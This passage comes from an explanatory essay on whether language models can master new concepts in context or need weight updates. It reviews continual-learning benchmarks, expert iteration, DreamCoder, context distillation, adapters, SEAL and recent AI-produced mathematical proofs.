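The study concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most of these situations. One part of that conclusion already looks too strong. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) uses the same three tasks but keeps a collection of earlier prompt functions instead of continually rewriting one prompt, and selects from it as needed. After the third task, the results in percentage points were as follows:

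| Method | Gain on the biology task | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA (one prompt, rewritten) | +4.6 | −11.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (weights) | +20.6 | −8.3 |
| The 20 most recent prompt functions, kept | +19.5 | −0.3 |

The forgetting evidently came from overwriting the prompt, and a system that saves its old prompts can mostly avoid it. But the new method relied on GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model, to revise the functions for Qwen3-8B. A new science would also require combining skills, which is harder than keeping three unrelated ones apart.

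### Full records against notes

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested leading models on longer sequences of related problems. This test is different from CL-bench, which uses specialist handbooks. In one sequence, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. A model that works this out early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the model has learned becomes false.

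To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its experience of earlier problems and once starting afresh on every problem. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

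The best result was a gain of 25.4%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of its previous work in its context. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it updated itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full record and 7.8% with a notepad, although an automatic memory system called Mem0 matched the full record at 20.2%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% at more than three times the cost.

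This supports Patel's complaint about notes but weakens the conclusion he draws from it. The notes lost something the models needed, but in this test, keeping the original text solved that without changing any weights. The models still learned poorly in absolute terms. They held on to early mistakes even after feedback had exposed the errors, and the leading system learned very little from poker, software maintenance, or a series of medical studies.

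The ranking can't show whether context is better than training, because Asawa and colleagues tested no system that updates its weights. They hope others will contribute some, but in mid-October 2026 the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed the same 12 systems. Sonnet 4.6 with its full record remained first by score and tied for first by gain with Claude Code, which works in one long conversation and compresses it as it grows. None of the stronger models released since the spring was on the list.

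### From news items to a new science

These experiments address only a small part of the disagreement, because none of them tests a long series of ideas in which a reader must master each one before the next makes sense. Each item in *New News* contains one idea, which a model can understand without the others. The system of categories has many more links, but almost all of them connect a thing to a broader category or to a property, and every model can already work with such links.

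The amount of material could also change the result. For their largest data sets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because the model did worse as the context grew. Fine-tuning has no such limit, so the advantage of prompting on a few hundred short documents might shrink or disappear with a whole textbook. But newer models handle long contexts better, and letting them reason before they answer would probably improve the results of prompting. It is hard to guess whether these improvements would outweigh the effect of a longer prompt.

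The tests are also short. The sequences in Continual Learning Bench have 12 to 120 problems, which is closer to a few weeks in a new job than to the twenty years Darwin spent on natural selection. In all the tests, the experimenters already knew what counted as a good answer. Nobody asked a model to add a useful concept of its own to the system it had learned and then build on it.

A fairer test of Byrnes's claim would use one long textbook of linked ideas and three copies of a capable model. The first copy would have the book in its context and no limit on its reasoning. Researchers would train the second on the book alone, and the third on the book and a large set of exercises. All three would then work on problems that go beyond the book and require more and more of its concepts at once. If Byrnes is right, the third copy would pull further ahead of the first as the number of concepts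 grew. The second would probably come last, since it would have the book in its weights but very little practice using it.

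## Training a model on what it has worked out

In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, fine-tuning on a text worked much better once a model had written out what the text implied. More generally, developers can have a system reason slowly about a problem, then train it to reach the same conclusion at once. In Anderson's theory, practice similarly turns a rule that people consult into a direct action. Game-playing programs have been trained this way since 2017, and games make it easy to measure how much the training helps.

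### Search and judgement in Hex and Go

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called their method expert iteration. They used it for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The "expert" is a tree search, a program that plays out thousands of continuations from a position and records which moves tend to win. The "apprentice" is a neural network that proposes a move without playing anything out. Each round has four steps:

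1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a supply of positions.
2. The expert searches each position for good moves.
3. Training adjusts the apprentice's weights so that it predicts what the expert found.
4. The expert uses the improved apprentice to guide its next searches.

In step 3, the apprentice learns how the expert divided its simulated games among the possible moves, as well as which move it chose. If the expert spent 6,000 of its 10,000 games on one move and 3,500 on another, the apprentice is trained to give those moves probabilities of 60% and 35%. This produced a player about 50 points stronger, on the Elo scale used in chess, than training on the chosen move alone.

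In step 4, the search decides which move to explore next by adding up the move's win rate so far, a bonus for moves it has rarely tried, and the term

100 × p / (n + 1)

Here p is the probability the apprentice gives the move and n is the number of times the search has tried it. With p = 0.3, the term starts at 30, far larger than any win rate, which can be at most 1. After 99 tries it has fallen to 0.3, and after 999 to 0.03. The apprentice's probabilities therefore determine where the search starts, and the results of the search gradually outweigh them.

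After training on 400,000 positions, the apprentice alone won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate. With the apprentice as a guide, the search won 97% of its games against the plain search. A plain search with twice as many simulated games won only 56%. These win rates correspond to Elo advantages of about 600 and 42 points. Matching the guided search would therefore take about 14 doublings, or more than 16,000 times as many simulated games, even if every doubling helped as much as the first. Consulting the apprentice made the search only twice as slow.

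As the rounds continued, later apprentices used fast judgement to comfortably beat the slow-reasoning experts that apprentices had learned from earlier in training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used an independently developed version of the method to learn Go from only the rules, and it outperformed the earlier AlphaGo. Anthony and colleagues estimate that it used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as their own program. Unlike their program, it also had the safeguard of adopting a new expert only if the new one beat the old one in a match.

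### How much search replaces how much training

A network that plays badly without search can still play well if it searches for long enough. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much more search a weaker network needs to match a stronger one. He trained about 200 networks on Hex boards of different sizes with AlphaZero, which learns by the same kind of loop, and varied how many positions they could examine before each move.

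On a nine-by-nine board, using ten times more computation in training let a player search about 15 times less and play equally well. For example, a player that needed to examine 450 positions per move would need only 30 after ten times more training, and two after a hundred times more. The reduction stops at one position per move, because no search is left to remove.

This supports the weak form of the claim that concepts must be in the weights. Over the range Jones tested, a less trained network could always match a more trained one by searching more. But the range was short, with at most 512 positions per move, and each network eventually benefited less from further search. Unlike a new science, Hex on a small board also has a fixed set of legal moves and a known best result.

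Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training for the same improvement, and was surprised that the two were so close. He explains that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all positions. The better choice therefore depends on how often a player will need the result. Training a concept into a model is probably worthwhile if every later step relies on it, but may not be if a researcher uses it only once.

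Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a network had found a key insight. He found only smooth improvement, though he warns that this could be specific to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength grew with training in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago.

### Writing a concept down and having a feel for it

A Hex network may have concepts, but it does not name them, and nobody can easily read them off its weights. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that stores its concepts in one place and its skill at using them in another. DreamCoder solves problems by writing short programs. For example, it might see a few lists of numbers next to the same lists in order, and have to write a program that sorts any list. It repeats a cycle with three phases:

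- While "awake", it searches for programs that solve the problems it has been given, trying the most promising ones first.
- In the "abstraction" phase, it looks for fragments that its solutions have in common and adds them to a library as new functions. It keeps a fragment if this makes the library and the rewritten solutions shorter in total.
- In the "dreaming" phase, it makes up problems by combining functions from the library at random, solves them, and trains a neural network to predict which functions a problem needs. It also trains the network on the solutions it found while awake.

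The common fragments are not always visible at first. A program that doubles every number in a list may look quite different from one that subtracts 1 from every number. DreamCoder rewrites both in many equivalent ways until it finds the pattern they share, which is applying an operation to each item.

Later concepts build on earlier ones. When working with lists, DreamCoder first learned to keep only the items that pass a test. It used this to find the largest number, then to find the *n*th largest, and finally to sort the list by taking the largest, the second largest and so on. The sorting program uses five functions. It would need 32 in the language DreamCoder started with, and Ellis and colleagues calculate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find that longer version.

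They estimate the difficulty of a search as breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of plausible functions at each step and depth is the length of the program. With ten starting functions, a program of 32 steps is one of 10³² possibilities. If the library adds 20 functions, each step has 30 options, but if the new functions shorten the program to five steps, it is one of only 24.3 million. The network provides something like the sense of relevance that chess masters seem to have. If it can narrow the options to five at each step, 3,125 programs remain.

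On 108 text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. In another experiment, it received numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, and after eight cycles it had learned 93% of them. It had also developed parts of vector algebra and a general inverse-square pattern that it used for both gravity and electric force.

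Ellis and colleagues also removed the library or the network and tested what was left. The difference was clearest in drawing pictures with a simulated pen and building towers from blocks. The full system learned to solve nearly 100% of the test problems, but neither reduced system ever solved more than 60%.

The system without the network could still write its concepts down and call them by name, but it had no trained sense of when to use them. This is good evidence that a written concept is much more useful to a system that has that sense. The system that had a network but could not form new concepts was limited in the same way, so training was not enough by itself either. *DreamCoder* (2021), a later version of the paper, also reports that systems with the network ended up with deeper libraries, in which more concepts built on other concepts. People, too, seem to need fluency most when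 they build a new concept on one they learned recently.

Ellis and colleagues also tried saving whole solutions for later use, much as people in Logan's theory remember cases they have solved. This never solved more problems than the full system did.

However, the comparison is unfair to a frozen language model. Without its network, DreamCoder searched almost blindly, whereas a language model reading the same library would already have a general sense of what is relevant from its training. The experiment shows that a system needs good judgement about its concepts, but not that this judgement has to come from training on those concepts. DreamCoder also relied on people to choose the problems and supply examples for checking the answers.

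### From the context into an adapter

For a language model, a new concept usually starts as text in the context. Context distillation trains a model to behave without a given text as it behaved with it. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers questions with the text in its context. Another copy, the student, sees only the questions, and training adjusts its weights until its answers match the teacher's. In the notation of Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, simplified slightly, training minimises the average of

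KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ q(y | x) )

Here c is the text, x is a question and y is an answer. The teacher and the student give each answer probabilities p and q, and KL measures how far q is from p. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 95% and the student gives it 5%. If we treat all wrong answers as a single answer, KL is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95), or about 2.65. It falls to zero when the student also reaches 95%.

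The student never sees the text and so can't rely on it, which avoids the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues found. But the student only learns to do what the teacher could already do, so if a model can't follow a textbook in its context, distillation gives it nothing better to imitate.

Distillation is also slow, since each new text needs its own round of training, usually on many model-written questions about the text. Charakorn and colleagues trained a separate network, a hypernetwork, to distill a text in one step. The language model reads a document, and the hypernetwork turns the numbers the model computes while reading into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a frozen model and remove again.

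Their adapters use LoRA, a common method that adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to a large table of weights. A large table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million numbers, while a rank 8 adapter for it contains only 2 × 8 × 4,000 = 64,000. Dherin and colleagues showed that a context is equivalent to changing the weights differently for every token. An adapter makes the same change for all tokens, so it can generally only approximate the effect of having the document in the context.

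The table shows how well a small model, Gemma-2-2B, answered questions about long documents that were no longer in its context. A score of 100% would mean that it did as well as it does with the documents in context.

| Method | Relative score | Time to absorb a document |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90.1% | 40 seconds |
| Adapter from the hypernetwork | 85.7% | 0.2 seconds |
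| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 7.8 minutes |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 70.4% | 73 seconds |

The method in the first row trains the model on the question it will have to answer, so the result is an upper limit and the method is not a practical option. Charakorn and colleagues expect ordinary distillation to overtake their method when given hundreds or thousands of generated questions, but it would take far longer.

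The original weights don't change, so removing the adapter restores the old model. But while the adapter is attached, the model may treat every question as if it were about the document. The hypernetwork also processes long documents in separate chunks of 8,000 tokens, which could be a serious problem for a textbook whose ninth chapter depends on its first.

On two of the three sets of long documents, the model did slightly better with both the adapter and the document than with the document alone. If this held for difficult material, a model could read a textbook, be trained on what it had worked out, and work out more on the next reading, much as each round of expert iteration improves the next search. But the effect was small and may have a more ordinary explanation. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the model used the adapter when the answer was in a part of the document that had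 been cut off, or when the document's length interfered with attention. They saw no such effect with short texts.

Other researchers have since extended the method. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a hypernetwork for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. With an adapter that the hypernetwork made from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points better than without it. This measures how well the model can reproduce a text, which it might do without being able to use what the text teaches. The system has not yet been tested on real tasks. In *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), a newer adapter generator beat earlier ones at answering questions about documents, but still did worse than a model that could read them. *vSFT* (2026) uses generated adapters to update an agent whenever a supervisor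 comments on its work.

### Models that write their own lessons

A model can write material for its own training instead of generating an adapter directly. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, which trains a model to do this well. The model reads a passage and lists its implications. SEAL trains an adapter on the list, then tests the adapted model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. It tries five lists for each passage and trains the model to write lists like the one that led to the best score. The adapter stores the passage's content, while the slower training makes the model better at writing such lists.

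*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that, in principle, a model could write any code to change itself. SEAL lets the model choose only training data and a few training settings.

The next table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B answered questions correctly without the passages. The right-hand column shows the results after a single round of training on 200 passages.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
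|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own implications, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After two rounds with 50 passages each, the lessons the small model wrote for itself worked slightly better than those written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Further rounds added little.

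Zweiger and colleagues also tested a model with 1 billion weights on eight grid puzzles, each with a few worked examples. The model chose how to vary the examples and how to train on them, then did the training and answered. It succeeded in 72.5% of its attempts, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose well and 0% when it only had the examples in its prompt. The result is weaker evidence for changing the weights than it looks, because the researchers had picked puzzles that they knew the model could solve with the right training.

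When a model using SEAL learned one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell, though they did not collapse. The method is also slow, because testing a single lesson takes 30 to 45 seconds. And it needs questions with known answers, which a pioneer in a new field doesn't have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context.

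The SEAL experiments used passages that the model could understand fully when it read them. They therefore show that SEAL, like distillation, preserves what a model can already work out from its context. Nobody has shown that SEAL can help a model master a subject it could not follow at first.

### Memories that change at different speeds

All these methods treat the context and the weights as separate places and copy material from one to the other. *Nested Learning* presents them as two memories that differ in how often they change. Attention takes in new material at every token, so its update frequency is effectively infinite. The MLP weights never change in ordinary use, so their update frequency is zero. The paper compares the model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the present moment but can't form new lasting memories.

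The proposed remedy is to fill the gap with several blocks of weights that change at different rates. For example, one block might change after every 1,000 tokens and another after every 100,000. As the model read a book, the fast block could adapt to the current chapter and the slow one could keep what remained useful throughout. The slow blocks can also help restore information that the fast ones have lost.

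In one experiment, a model had to learn two little-known languages, Kalamang and Manchu, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost much of the first language when it started on the second. A version with three levels of memory kept nearly all of the first language.

Some of this model's weights change as it reads, so it makes little sense to ask whether a concept is in the weights or in the context. Byrnes could welcome the design, because he has never denied that a system that changes its weights can learn. But the design makes it harder to distinguish sharply between information and knowledge, if the two can differ only in how long a system keeps them. Still, two languages are far less to learn than a new science, and updating the weights more often may not improve them.

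### Could a closed group of models teach itself?

A group of models that kept training on its own work would be a continual learner by Byrnes's standard. He still doubts that it could develop useful new concepts this way, but he offered no argument for that doubt in the comments under his essay.

A reader asked why not, pointing to a newly published system for mathematics whose progress seemed to resemble that of human mathematicians. The reader conceded that the system had probably not produced any useful new concepts. Byrnes declined to argue the point, replying "Time will tell!", but he mentioned one difference that he considers important. The system relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, to determine which proofs were valid, whereas people did mathematics long before proof checkers existed.

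This is a fair point about the comparison with people, but it doesn't show that the loop would fail. Lean is an ordinary program, and a sealed data centre could contain a copy. If models could use it to build new mathematics, they would still be doing so without help from anyone outside. Byrnes's reply is stronger for subjects that have no such checker, which is most of them.

The successful systems in this area all had a reliable test of their work. The rules of Hex determine who has won, DreamCoder's problems came with examples of correct output, and SEAL had questions with known answers. Without such a test, mistakes can accumulate. If each new concept has a 98% chance of being sound, a result that depends on ten of them has an 82% chance of resting only on sound ones, and a result that depends on 50 has a 36% chance.

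The same arithmetic applies to human mathematicians, who can also disagree about whether a proof is valid. They manage by testing ideas on small cases, looking for counterexamples and reading one another's work. Models can do all of these things to some extent, so Byrnes would need a reason to think they can't do them well enough. His critics would need an example of a closed loop that works without Lean.

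Even a perfect proof checker can't determine whether a definition is worth having. A model could prove thousands of correct theorems about ◇ and learn nothing that anyone would want to use. DreamCoder partly solves this by keeping a concept only if the concept makes its solutions shorter, which no person has to judge. This works for problems the system has already solved, but it may undervalue a concept whose main use is in problems nobody has thought of yet. DreamCoder also doesn't choose its own problems, and Ellis and colleagues call that ability an important next step.

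A closed group could keep new concepts as text in a shared library, see which ones proved useful, and train only on those. Anderson's argument about faulty procedures suggests that mistakes would be easier to correct while a concept was still text.

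## Discoveries made with and without weight updates

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the well-known unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Similar results followed over the summer and autumn. If the models' weights stayed fixed while they worked, these results are the best evidence so far of what a frozen model can discover.

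But a new theorem doesn't necessarily contain a new concept, and Byrnes's argument doesn't apply to results that only combine existing concepts. The proofs therefore need to be checked for new concepts as well as for correctness.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Companies that announce such results rarely disclose their failures, their costs, or how much help people gave. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test that avoids these problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours, and must write a proof or disproof in Lean for another program to check.

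The model can use a computer algebra system, helper agents, a memory for notes, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It is not trained in this set-up, so whatever it works out about a problem has to stay in its context or files.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more:

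| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers with distinct sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: graphs that are almost two-colourable | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: primes that divide sums | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside graphs | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: how many edges a graph can have | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

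All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Another 56 conjectures had two to five attempts each, 172 in total, and none succeeded. By 29 October, the test's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, counting solutions from any source. Many of the 17 were in a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

The scores may understate what the models can do, since a model might find an argument and fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance result. Its 18-page written proof took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked.

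Astra's six disproofs of conjecture 74 seem to contain three distinct arguments, and so do its four proofs of conjecture 126. If a model solves a problem on every attempt, and in several different ways, the problem was probably easy to solve with the concepts the model already had.

### What the proofs contain

Conjecture 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, dates from 1962. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of them, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. The conjecture is that any graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, if n is at least k.

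Astra's proof goes through every possible ordering of the graph's points and counts the later points that an edge joins to the first one. If the graph has m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!, because either end of an edge can come first and the other n − 1 points can follow in any order. (The sign ! means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one, so 4! = 24.) For a tree T, the proof then uses a quantity C(T). This is the part of the count in which the points listed so far already contain a copy of T that starts at the first point. An argument that builds up T step by step shows that

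2m(n − 1)! ≤ C(T) + (k − 2)n!

If the graph contains no copy of T, then C(T) is zero, and the inequality implies that m is at most (k − 2)n/2. So a graph with more edges than that must contain T. For example, if the graph has four points and three edges, and T is a path through three points, the left side is 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 and the last term is 24. C(T) is therefore at least 12, so the graph must contain the path.

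The proof introduces the definition C(T) and builds on it, so in a narrow sense a frozen model used a new concept to discover something. But C(T) can be defined in one sentence using orderings, edges and copies of a tree, all of which the model knew from training. It is much closer to ◇ than to a concept that depends on many layers of earlier definitions.

Conjecture 1 is even older, and Erdős dated it to 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In {3, 5, 6, 7} the fraction is 7/16, and the best known construction had brought it down to about 0.22. Astra showed that the fraction can be as small as one likes in large enough sets.

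The proof uses linear algebra to construct larger and larger matrices with certain properties, then turns them into sets of numbers. While trying to understand it, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found that more natural. Matrices and lattices are both old concepts. Byrnes gives linear algebra as an example of a subject that a model could not learn from its context, but Astra had learned it in training.

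The disproof of conjecture 74 deletes a few edges of a graph at a time until two colours are enough to colour its points with no edge joining two of the same colour. It then restores the edges in stages, controlling where a third colour appears. Adamczewski and Bloom call the argument elementary.

Judging by these summaries, all three proofs combine known concepts and add, at most, small definitions. But the summaries are provisional because mathematicians have not yet studied the proofs properly. Bloom considers the proof of conjecture 571 the hardest of the five and says it will take time to understand how it relates to earlier work. Nobody can yet say whether that proof contains a significant new concept. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to existing methods.

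### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published many more results, with less information about each. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure and took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each family counts as one problem, the model solved about 9%, but OpenAI has not said which problems it failed to solve.

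A single prompt and three hours of reasoning suggest that the weights stayed fixed during each attempt, but they may have changed between attempts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI had earlier said an internal model solved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". If OpenAI tested successive versions of the model during training, a later version might have learned from an earlier one's proofs. Fixed weights could then have produced each proof, but not the whole collection.

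The manuscripts have also been checked less than the Erdős proofs. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day of their release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It revised another 14 to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*).

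About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Hindustan Times' earlier article, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), counted Lean versions for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. OpenAI had promised to add more Lean proofs, which may explain the difference. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

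The withdrawn manuscripts show that some of the results built on others. This could count against Byrnes if a model had introduced a difficult concept in one manuscript and developed it in the next. But a family of related results can also consist of alternative proofs or simple consequences, and OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372.

The background to one of OpenAI's earlier results is better documented. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which included a proof that non-sofic groups exist. Groups are the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and a non-sofic group is one that rearrangements of finite sets cannot approximate. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two recent papers by people contained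 crucial steps towards the result, and that OpenAI's announcement did not mention those papers. OpenAI's mathematicians did try to credit the ideas in their own paper. The model therefore seems to have combined or extended ideas that people had recently introduced, though this doesn't show how much the model added.

In thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, one commenter claims that two publicly available models have since proved the same result in ordinary chats. If they did so without finding the published proof online, the main obstacle may have been that nobody had asked them to prove it.

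A large improvement doesn't prove that there is a new concept either, because it could come from combining old ideas in a way nobody had tried. The time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n raised to some power, and one of the October manuscripts claims to lower the best known power from about 2.37 to 2.25. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), compared this improvement to Bob Beamon's record long jump.

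### Proofs that nobody can read yet

If a model has built many layers of new concepts, they are most likely to be found in the longest proofs. In September OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. A large group of agents had worked on it for about 88 hours. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Oxford mathematician James Maynard says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

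OpenAI later announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a committee of five physicists is keeping the proof private until they are convinced it is correct. At 800 tokens a page, the finished text alone would be about 918,000 tokens. A model with a million-token window would have little room left to think, so it would have needed to rely on earlier parts of the proof without keeping all of them in context. That seems to require fluency, or at least very good notes, but the public record doesn't show which the model relied on.

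Researchers could use Lean to measure part of the answer. A Lean file names every new definition, and a program can trace which definitions use which. Researchers could count the layers of new definitions beneath a theorem and calculate how long the proof would be if they expanded every definition into terms from Lean's existing library. A proof with two shallow layers mostly combines old concepts. If a proof had fifteen layers, each using the one below many times, the model would have had to treat at least some of the new concepts as units.

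This count would need care, because many definitions in Lean only save typing. The code may also contain a different argument from the paper's. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof, although Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. Researchers would also need the model's reasoning to see whether it used a new concept directly or kept going back to the definition.

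Even this would miss some of what mathematicians do with concepts. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures how well a model solves problems, and that finding the right question is often harder. Infobae reports that some mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed several of its own problems, because the questions were too specific or too contrary to expert opinion for anyone at the company to have thought of them. OpenAI did not comment.

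### Training on the problem itself

Test-time training changes a model's weights while it works on a problem. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) used it on problems in mathematics, programming and biology for which a computer can score every attempt. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, made many attempts at one problem, and reinforcement learning then made it more likely to produce attempts like the best ones. This cycle repeated, with the best attempts also serving as starting points for new ones. It cost a few hundred dollars per problem.

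One of the problems was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which is to find the value of a constant. Each better construction lowers the upper limit on that value. The best construction by a person gave 0.380927. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which frozen models repeatedly rewrite programs, reached 0.380924, and test-time training reached 0.380876. The improvement on AlphaEvolve is only about 0.01%, but it is 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's improvement on the human result. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave a frozen copy of gpt-oss-120b the same number of attempts, it did worse than the copy they trained.

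AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, writes proofs in Lean and learns through a loop much like expert iteration. It also uses reinforcement learning at test time, a method DeepMind described in Nature in 2025. For a hard problem, it generates many variants, such as special cases and simpler versions, and trains on those it can prove or disprove until it can solve the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest. It took two to three days of computing for each problem, while contestants had four and a half hours for three problems.

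Olympiad problems require ingenuity but no concepts beyond those that strong students know. AlphaProof's success therefore shows that changing the weights can help a system find a proof, but not that the system learned a new concept. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the same competition by reasoning in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Training on the individual problem, as AlphaProof did, is evidently not the only way to solve such problems.

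### A new concept or a narrower search

The gains from test-time training might mean that the model learned a new concept, or that training made it concentrate on the kind of attempt that was already working.

Suppose a frozen model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the winning idea in any one attempt. In 25,600 independent attempts, it has about a 23% chance of producing it at least once. If training on promising attempts raises the chance per attempt to 1 in 100, the model is almost certain to find the idea within 1,000 attempts. This would be a large and useful gain, but the model could already produce the idea before training.

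To distinguish the two explanations, one could remove the trained model's earlier attempts from its context and test it on new problems that call for the same idea but have different answers. If the model had learned a concept, it should do much better than before training, including on problems that look quite different, whereas it should gain little if it had only narrowed its search. Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed their method to find a single excellent solution, not to make the model better at other problems, so their scores can't show which explanation is right.

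A second test could check whether the concept has to be in the weights. Researchers could put a clear explanation of the winning idea in a frozen model's context, then give it and the trained model the same new problems and the same amount of computation. If the frozen model did as well, training would have been a way to find the idea, but text would be enough to use it. If the trained model still did better, that would support Byrnes.

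It would also help to measure how probable the winning attempt was under the original weights. If it was probable enough that luck and more sampling could explain the discovery, that would favour the narrower-search explanation. A very low probability would be less conclusive, because any particular long text is improbable, and a model can reach a distant idea through a series of small, likely steps.

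### What earlier training explains

Someone who thinks that concepts must be in the weights can reply that frozen models solve these problems only because earlier training made them fluent in the relevant mathematics. The Erdős results support this, since five models had the same tools, library and budget, and only the newest solved anything. GPT-5.6 Sol could look up the same papers as GPT-6 Astra but solved none of the problems. As with ARC-AGI-3, better results came from new weights.

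This is good evidence that discovery requires fluency in old concepts, which people who think context may be enough can accept. It is much weaker evidence that new concepts must also be trained into the weights. Training may have given Astra a better grasp of graph theory, but it may also have made the model better at reasoning with concepts it had just defined. The test scores cannot distinguish between these effects.

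The reply also cannot explain away every possible success. If a frozen model introduced a difficult concept and proved a long series of results that relied on it, earlier training would explain the model's general ability, but the new concept would still have existed only in its context. The proofs that Bloom has summarised do not do this, but the very long ones might.

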